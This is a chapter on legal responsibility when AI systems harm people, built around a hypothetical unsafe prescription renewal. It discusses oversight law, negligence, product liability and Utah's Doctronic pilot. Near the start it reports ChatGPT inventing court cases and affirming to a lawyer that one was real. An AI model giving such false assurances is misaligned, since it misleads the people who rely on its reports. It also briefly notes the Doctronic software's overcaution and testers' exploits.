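Sometimes the person who signs is the right one to blame. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in an injury suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had accepted its answer that it was. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

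These lawyers met every condition for a meaningful sign-off. They were trained to find cases, they could have searched a legal database for these ones within minutes, and nobody would have penalised them for deleting a false citation. The search would also have shown conclusively whether the cases existed. Automation bias may explain why they trusted ChatGPT, but it is a poor excuse when checking is this easy. Courts have since found invented citations in many other filings, so the threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem.

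The doctor's position is between the lawyers' and Vasquez's. She can open one kidney result in seconds, just as the lawyers could look up a case. But she may not be able to do that for forty renewals an hour while also checking each patient's other results and drugs. A forum that judges her should therefore ask both whether she opened this result and how many renewals the hospital expected her to approve.

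### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Jurors may judge a doctor differently depending on whether she followed an AI system's advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected treatment advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either standard care or something unusual, and the patient was harmed in every case.

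When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. Participants seemed to consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to find the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if there had been no AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect, presumably because they could then see why a radiologist might dismiss one of its warnings.

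Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so short written cases are only a rough guide to verdicts. But doctors may respond to what they expect jurors to think. If the doctor refuses a renewal that the software recommended and the patient has a stroke, she has to explain why she ignored the software. If she approves a renewal that turns out to be dangerous, she can at least point out that the software agreed with her. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame may therefore approve renewals she doubts. Worry about being liable either way helps explain why some doctors have asked for legal protection when they use AI.

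### Laws that require human oversight

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. That person may then take the blame for choices the agency and the developer made.

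Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that the oversight works, and the public would be able to review the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use. Most current rules only require an agency to show that a person is present.

The experiments on automation bias largely support Green's first criticism, though "cannot" is too strong. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study reached the right answer in a third of the cases that the tool got wrong. Correcting that share of errors would be valuable if the software were less accurate or its errors did great harm.

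The best-known law of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

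The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related criticism in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the law focuses on developers and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A developer can't control how many renewals a hospital gives each doctor. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article expressly guarantees them enough time or protects them from being penalised for refusing.

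However, Article 14 is more flexible than Green's criticism might suggest. It requires oversight to match a system's risks and doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must usually confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. For the renewal software, a hospital might be able to comply by having doctors review flagged cases and a random sample, and by having an owner who can stop the service.

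There are good reasons to keep such a law even if reviewers miss many errors. Without it, a developer could sell software that nobody at the hospital can interpret or switch off. A doctor who wants to see the kidney result beside each recommendation can also make a stronger case to her managers if the law requires that she be able to understand and override the software.

None of this is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the renewal software if it counts as a medical device. Systems on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

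The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The people writing the rest could adopt much of Green's proposal by asking for evidence that oversight works. Under such a standard, a hospital whose doctors caught only 15 of 100 planted dangerous renewals would have to give them more time, improve the screen or find another safeguard.

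## How the law assigns the loss

The woman who collapsed needs money for her care and lost earnings, so she has to find someone with a legal duty to pay. She could sue the doctor for negligence, the hospital for its own negligence or as the doctor's employer, or the developer for selling a defective product. Her chances of winning each claim depend largely on whether a doctor approved the renewal.

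### Four routes to compensation

If the doctor decided alone, the woman has an ordinary negligence claim and must prove the elements described earlier. If the doctor signed off on the software's recommendation, a court would ask whether a competent doctor would have relied on it without opening the kidney result. Few courts have ruled on this, and the answer may change once most competent doctors rely on such software. Relying on it will then look less careless, and ignoring it may look more careless. If the software renewed the drug overnight, the doctor made no decision about this renewal that a court could call careless.

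An employer usually has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if it chose and trained them well. In England, a patient injured by a hospital doctor's negligence would normally sue the NHS body that employs the doctor. American hospitals can sometimes avoid paying because many of their doctors are independent contractors. This kind of claim requires a careless employee, and software is not an employee. If a hospital replaces the doctor with software, the patient may therefore lose her simplest claim against the hospital, even though the mistake and the injury are the same.

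She can still argue that the hospital was careless. It chose the software, decided how many renewals each doctor would approve and, in the earlier example, raised the risk threshold. A doctor would have seen her case under the old threshold, but she also has to show that this doctor would probably have stopped the drug. She can probably show this if the hospital's doctors catch 60% of dangerous recommendations. If they catch only 40%, the hospital can reply that its doctor would probably have approved the renewal anyway, and she would then have to show that the poor checking was also the hospital's fault.

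In a product liability claim against the developer, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. In practice, the difference can be small, because many American courts call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have used a safer one, which is close to asking whether it took enough care. These courts compare the product with a safer design rather than with a doctor, so software that harms fewer patients than doctors do can still be defective.

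American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. If it is, the developer may argue that it only had to warn doctors of the software's limits, because courts usually let makers of drugs and medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient. That argument is much weaker for overnight renewals, because no doctor reviews them before they reach the patient.

| Claim | Doctor alone | Doctor signs off | Software alone |
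|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's negligence | Strong | Depends on what she could see and how long she had | Weak |
| Employer's liability | Follows from the doctor's negligence | Follows from the doctor's negligence | Probably none |
| Hospital's own negligence | Possible if its records system hid the result | Possible, for example over workload | Possible, for example over the threshold |
| Product liability for the renewal software | None | Possible | Possible |

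### How much care is enough

The best-known formula for deciding whether someone was careless comes from a case about a barge. In 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. The appeal judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reasoned that a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

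B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Under the Hand formula, the doctor should have opened the kidney result. Opening it takes a minute, worth $2.50. If skipping it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300,000 injury, the expected harm is $30. Because the formula counts the patient's loss, it justifies the minute even though the risk to the doctor's own licence was too small to do so.

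Under the formula, a hospital can also be found not negligent. In the earlier example of 10 million renewals, having a doctor sign off on every one cost more than the injuries it would prevent. The hospital would therefore not be negligent for omitting the sign-offs, though it might be for omitting a cheaper precaution.

Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. American judges usually tell jurors only that people must take reasonable care, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In claims against doctors, courts in both countries mainly compare the doctor's conduct with what competent colleagues do, so the formula is more useful for judging a hospital or a developer. Companies may also be wary of writing down such calculations. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for having weighed the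 cost of a safety measure against the value of the lives it would save.

### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it cheaply

Several parties may each fail the Hand test for the same injury. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should consider placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

Suppose 300,000 of the 10 million renewals are for drugs like the woman's, in patients who have had a blood test since their last renewal. If nobody looks at the results, 1 in 10,000 of these patients is seriously harmed. That makes 30 injuries, valued at $9 million in total, and any one of three groups could prevent them all.

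| Who acts | Precaution | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds one check that holds back renewals when a result is abnormal | $200,000 |
| Doctors | Spend a minute opening the results before each of the 300,000 renewals | $750,000 |
| Hospitals | Fifty hospitals each build their own check for $100,000 | $5,000,000 |

Each precaution costs less than the $9 million of harm, so a court applying the Hand formula could find all three groups negligent. But paying for the same protection three times would be wasteful. If the developer had to pay for the injuries, it would build the check for $200,000, whereas doctors in that position might spend $750,000 to achieve the same result.

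The doctors could pay the developer to build the check and save more than half a million dollars, but thousands of them would have to organise themselves first. A large hospital group could negotiate for the check when it buys the software, although a small clinic probably could not. The woman has no contract with the developer and doesn't know that the check is missing.

Who can most easily prevent an error depends on what went wrong. The developer can most easily add a missing check, but only the hospital can avoid giving a doctor forty renewals an hour. If the developer always paid for everything, the hospital would have less reason to keep that workload reasonable. This is one argument for dividing the loss, although a court must then decide the size of each share.

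### Companies that disown their software

Some companies have argued that they are not responsible for what their AI systems tell people. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sued for the difference, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

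In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another.

A Munich court considered a similar defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

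Neither case involved a physical injury, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Still, both rulings would help the woman if the hospital argued that its software, not the hospital, had renewed her prescription.

Schneier goes further and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their mistakes, so excusing it when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them. Under this rule, a hospital would be liable for a careless overnight renewal by its software just as it is for one by an employee, and the woman would regain the claim she lost when software replaced the doctor. A court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness by software. It could ask whether a competent doctor with the same records would have renewed the drug.

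Liability of this kind might make some services too expensive to offer. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries and calculates that this could mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. Most mistakes are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier thinks it would be good if liability forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

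California has barred one version of the defence. Since 1 January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI system that they built, altered or used, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The woman would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

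The maker of an agent can also be liable. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday directly liable alongside them. The court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. If other courts extend the theory to medicine, a developer that takes over part of a hospital's work could be liable to the hospital's patients.

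### Contract terms that leave the decision to doctors

A developer is more likely to avoid liability if its contract gives the final decision to a professional. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided a wrongful death case involving a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

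The developer's position resembles Google's failed argument, since both companies relied on someone else to check the output. Doctors, however, are trained and paid to check, whereas people searching the web are not. Whether that difference justifies the result depends on whether the doctor could check. If the renewal software left the kidney result off her screen, a clause calling her the decision-maker would misdescribe her role. Such a clause would also contradict the product's purpose in the case of overnight renewals.

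Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. That may well be the trend, but the Alabama case is an exception.

Similar terms are common with software that writes doctors' notes. An opinion article in KevinMD (2026) describes how the vendor disclaims responsibility, the clinician signs the note and the health system deploys the tool. When the note is wrong, each party can blame another.

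Contracts can also move a loss after a court has assigned it. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the woman $300,000, but the hospital has agreed to reimburse the developer for any claims (an indemnity). She receives the same amount, but the clause leaves the developer with little financial reason to spend $200,000 on the check that would have prevented all 30 injuries. The hospitals would pay for the injuries instead, and building the check would cost them 25 times as much.

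Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to PYMNTS. Courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed the system or controlled it in practice. An indemnity therefore can't stop the woman from suing the developer, though it may determine who ultimately pays.

### Dividing the fault

A jury can also find both the person and the company at fault. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

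McGee admitted he had been careless. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, in part because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

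In the Uber crash in Arizona, by contrast, only the driver was held criminally liable. Civil juries can divide responsibility by percentage, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party. One verdict can't show how other juries would divide the blame, and the $200 million in punitive damages reflects what this jury thought of Tesla's conduct.

The case also shows how much can depend on access to evidence. Tesla said for years that it did not have key data the car recorded during the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's computer. A patient harmed by renewal software that runs on a company's servers would have no device to examine.

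Suppose a jury values the woman's injury at $300,000 and holds the hospital 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the doctor 20%. In Florida, each would usually owe only its own share. If the developer had gone bankrupt, she would lose its $90,000 share. In England, she could normally collect the full $300,000 from any one of them, and that defendant would then have to recover the others' shares. The English rule protects injured people better, but it may leave a hospital paying for a developer's mistakes.

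### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Lawyers were unsure whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The revised directive expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

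An injured person must still show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning might affect its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold the makers of learning systems responsible for such behaviour. The EU avoids his objection by making the manufacturer pay without claiming that it deserves blame.

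The directive also addresses the woman's lack of evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the software was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

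Some cases are too technical for an injured person to prove even with the documents. If the woman would face excessive difficulty proving a defect but can show that one was likely, the court must presume it. The court can presume in the same way that the defect caused her injury. National courts will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive, and they may disagree.

The developer only has to disclose evidence that it has, so if it routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, she may not benefit from the presumption that applies when a company withholds evidence. She would then have to rely on the rule for cases of excessive difficulty. A developer that kept no records might struggle to rebut the presumption under that rule, because it would have little evidence to use.

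A manufacturer can't use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person, so a clause like the one in Alabama would not protect the developer from the woman's claim. It also can't argue that the software was safe when sold if it later made the software dangerous with an update or failed to supply an update needed for safety. It can usually still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence.

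The directive helps the woman much less against the hospital. It covers manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers, but covers a deployer only in special cases, such as when it substantially modifies the product. Raising a threshold that the developer designed to be adjustable would probably not count as a substantial modification. She would have to sue the hospital for negligence under national law, without the directive's presumptions.

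The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims of this kind. It would have let courts order developers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. A European patient therefore has a clearer claim over a flaw in the software than over a hospital's careless use of it.

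The older rules also continue to apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. If the developer placed the renewal software on the market before then, the woman would have to use the older rules, unless a later update had changed the software so much that it counted as a new product.

### Moving responsibility away from the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car behaves, whereas the rules above divide the loss after an accident. Before the car can drive itself on public roads, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving.

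That person, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, keeps some duties. For example, they must have insurance and must take over when the car signals them to, provided it gives them enough time. If the car breaks traffic rules while driving itself, regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. A company that hides safety information from regulators commits a crime.

A separate Act, from 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays anyone injured by a car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to understand the software or find the faulty part. The government has planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

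The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road and so could not qualify as self-driving. But the Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise persuade drivers to stop paying attention while leaving them legally responsible for the result.

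A similar law for prescriptions would make a company responsible for overnight renewals from the start and protect the doctor from discipline over cases she never saw. A rule for renewals she signs off would be harder to write. The British Act works because a car is either driving itself or not, at least in law, whereas a doctor with 90 seconds per renewal is partly in control.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

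The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, published a proposal for such shared decisions in October 2026. It would assign responsibility according to who had the authority to act, the information needed to see the danger and the ability to prevent the harm. The association argues that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

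The test is easy to apply to the overnight renewal, because the doctor had no part in the decision. The hospital had authority over the threshold, and the developer had authority over the model's instructions. The test is harder to apply to the renewal that the doctor signed off. She had the authority to refuse it, and if one click would have shown her the kidney result, she arguably had the information too. Whether she could have prevented the harm depends on how much time she had, which the hospital controlled.

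The test resembles Calabresi's idea, since authority and information usually make prevention cheap. An attorney for the association told a panel that liability should fall on whoever is "best situated to manage the risks", according to Medical Economics. But the test includes no rule for dividing the loss when several parties each meet it in part.

In November the association went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organisation held responsible for the resulting errors. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

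This protection could conflict with the October test. A doctor might use the renewal software as intended and still ignore a dangerous kidney result it displayed. She would have had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm, yet a broadly written law might protect her. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting her only when she could not reasonably have noticed the mistake.

Protecting doctors from liability could also leave patients without compensation. If the woman's state protected the doctor, and its courts accepted a licence term that left medical decisions to the doctor, neither the doctor nor the developer would have to pay. The hospital could then be the only defendant left, and it would argue that it had bought reputable software and employed competent doctors. Lawmakers should make sure that somebody else is liable before the protection takes effect.

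The American Medical Association has an interest in moving liability away from its members, and it has previously argued that doctors' liability for using AI should be limited and should follow existing malpractice law. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, since research on moral crumple zones suggests that doctors sometimes bear more blame than their control over AI justifies.

State medical boards have taken nearly the opposite view. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that principles issued by the boards' national federation would make the doctor solely liable for harm from AI tools, and that the AMA preferred shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by how much the federation emphasised doctors. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers. The boards may take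 this view because they license doctors and have no power over software companies, so the doctor is the only party they can discipline.

Bettelheim reports that in discussions about federal regulation, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because they say the systems' inner workings make flaws hard to find. This is a fair point about flaws inside the model, but the arrangement also suits the hospitals, which would otherwise have to pay for the monitoring and could be sued for doing it badly. Hospitals are also much better placed than any developer to notice that their own patients are collapsing soon after renewals.

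Device makers want to limit that monitoring. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current methods for evaluating medical devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The objection has some merit, because monitoring low-risk products closely would waste money. But monitoring also produces evidence that injured patients could use against manufacturers, which gives AdvaMed's members another reason to resist it.

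The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it oversees only software that legally counts as a medical device. A hospital that buys other AI tools could be sued over them before any regulator has examined them. PYMNTS reports Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are firmer. For the renewal software, one such standard could be the $200,000 check on blood results. If a few developers added it, the others would struggle to explain to a jury why they hadn't.

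## Licensing, insuring or giving legal standing to AI

A lawsuit begins only after someone has been hurt, but doctors also need a licence before they treat anyone, and most carry insurance in case they injure a patient. Some regulators and companies are now trying to build the same protections for AI. Utah has gone furthest with prescriptions. In January 2026 it launched a programme that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing them. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

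### What Utah agreed to waive

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to see how its AI performs, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. Doctronic's software checks her dispensing history, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries.

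The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed terms. The state's licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who relies on the software only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with patients. Patients keep their right to sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

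The promise to named doctors weakens one of the state's main assurances. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that a licensed doctor's name appears on each refill, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". A patient could still sue that doctor, but the division has agreed not to discipline her if she only supplied her name. The promise probably matters little while a doctor reviews every renewal, because she is then doing more than supplying her name. Once the software works alone, there may be no individual whose licence is at risk.

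The agreement also excuses the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient might need a court order to see it.

A state can't waive federal law. On this point, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the software in a newer Utah pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA should have reviewed it first (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

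### Three stages of review

Under the original agreement, a doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

The office has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the second stage. The office still has to approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets are weak evidence about renewals of blood thinners.

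The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. The office's FAQ page does describe a threshold for its newer pilots, in which AI may choose a patient's first treatment. The software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it.

Even a perfect score would not rule out rare harms. If 1,250 renewals produced no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 420, by the rule of three. The early stages can catch common mistakes, but the monthly samples would have to catch the rest, and they cover at most 10% of renewals.

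### Five months of results

In May 2026, the office published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the figures from the state's data sheet. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

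Some accounts give the agreement rate as 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one doctor was satisfied in 97% of recommended renewals. The lower figure is the better guide because the second doctors reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. They would presumably have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctors approved if they had reviewed those too.

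*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest rate any system could achieve on this test.

The software also erred towards caution. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it passed to them did not need a doctor. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save patients time, but the software would also approve more dangerous renewals unless it became better at telling them from safe ones. The office has said it is in no hurry to make the software less overcautious.

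Doctronic's own doctors produced these agreement figures. Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who led the review of malpractice studies described earlier, wrote a commentary criticising the pilot for not planning an independent evaluation (summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, March 2026). The state has since started one.

A more basic problem is that the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Doctronic's list includes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can raise potassium just as the woman's tablets did. If she had used Doctronic, the software would have asked about recent illness and blood tests, but she might not have known that her kidneys were failing, and a dispensing history contains no laboratory results. A careful reviewer might have asked for those results, but a less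 careful one would have seen reassuring answers and agreed with the renewal, and the pilot would have counted her case as a success.

The office recognised this danger in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), conceding that full medical records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the conditions the pilot covers. But it decided against requiring them. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Doctors also often approve renewals without looking closely at recent results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

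The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, since the woman's own doctor never opened the kidney result. The memorandum's other main argument is weaker because it relies on the drug list to exclude medicines that need routine lab tests. Doctors are generally advised to check kidney function and potassium in patients who take lisinopril. The office did propose blood tests for chlorthalidone, another blood pressure drug, and it has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

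About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the software, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

### A board that can only advise

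In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose, have new side effects or be taking a drug that no longer works.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, it objected that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open meetings law.

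In Bovens's terms, the board could question the actor and judge its conduct but couldn't impose consequences. The office can impose them, but it aims to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so stopping the pilot would mean abandoning its own project. The board has interests too, since its members belong to the professions whose work the software could take over. These interests are a reason to involve both bodies, which have since set up a joint working group to review new proposals.

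The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. Seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage and had not made that move. The results therefore describe AI-assisted decisions and are only indirect evidence of how the software would perform alone. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond it required a new decision by the office.

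Utah has let another company, Nolla Health, go further by allowing its software to prescribe creams and other skin treatments for acne to patients who have never had them before. A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues them itself and a doctor reviews them daily, ASCO AI in Oncology reports. Acne is a sensible place to start because the wrong cream rarely does lasting damage.

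### A malpractice policy and a $200 cap

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the policy holds the software to the standard of a physician. If so, a patient could claim for a careless prescription renewal by the software much as she could for one by a doctor.

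However, the memorandum quotes a clause in the company's terms of service under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same part of the terms stated that patients had no doctor–patient relationship with the service and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

The insurance would be worth very little if those terms were enforceable. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, and under the cap Doctronic would owe a patient with a $300,000 injury a few hundred dollars at most. A court might well have refused to enforce the terms. In 1963 California's Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, and many American courts take a similar view of such releases in medical care. But a patient who read the terms might have given up on a claim without asking a lawyer.

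The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its FAQ page now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, which doesn't help a patient if the company has run out of money.

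Mello told Marketplace that the courts have not worked out when a company like Doctronic would be liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### Licensing the company or the system

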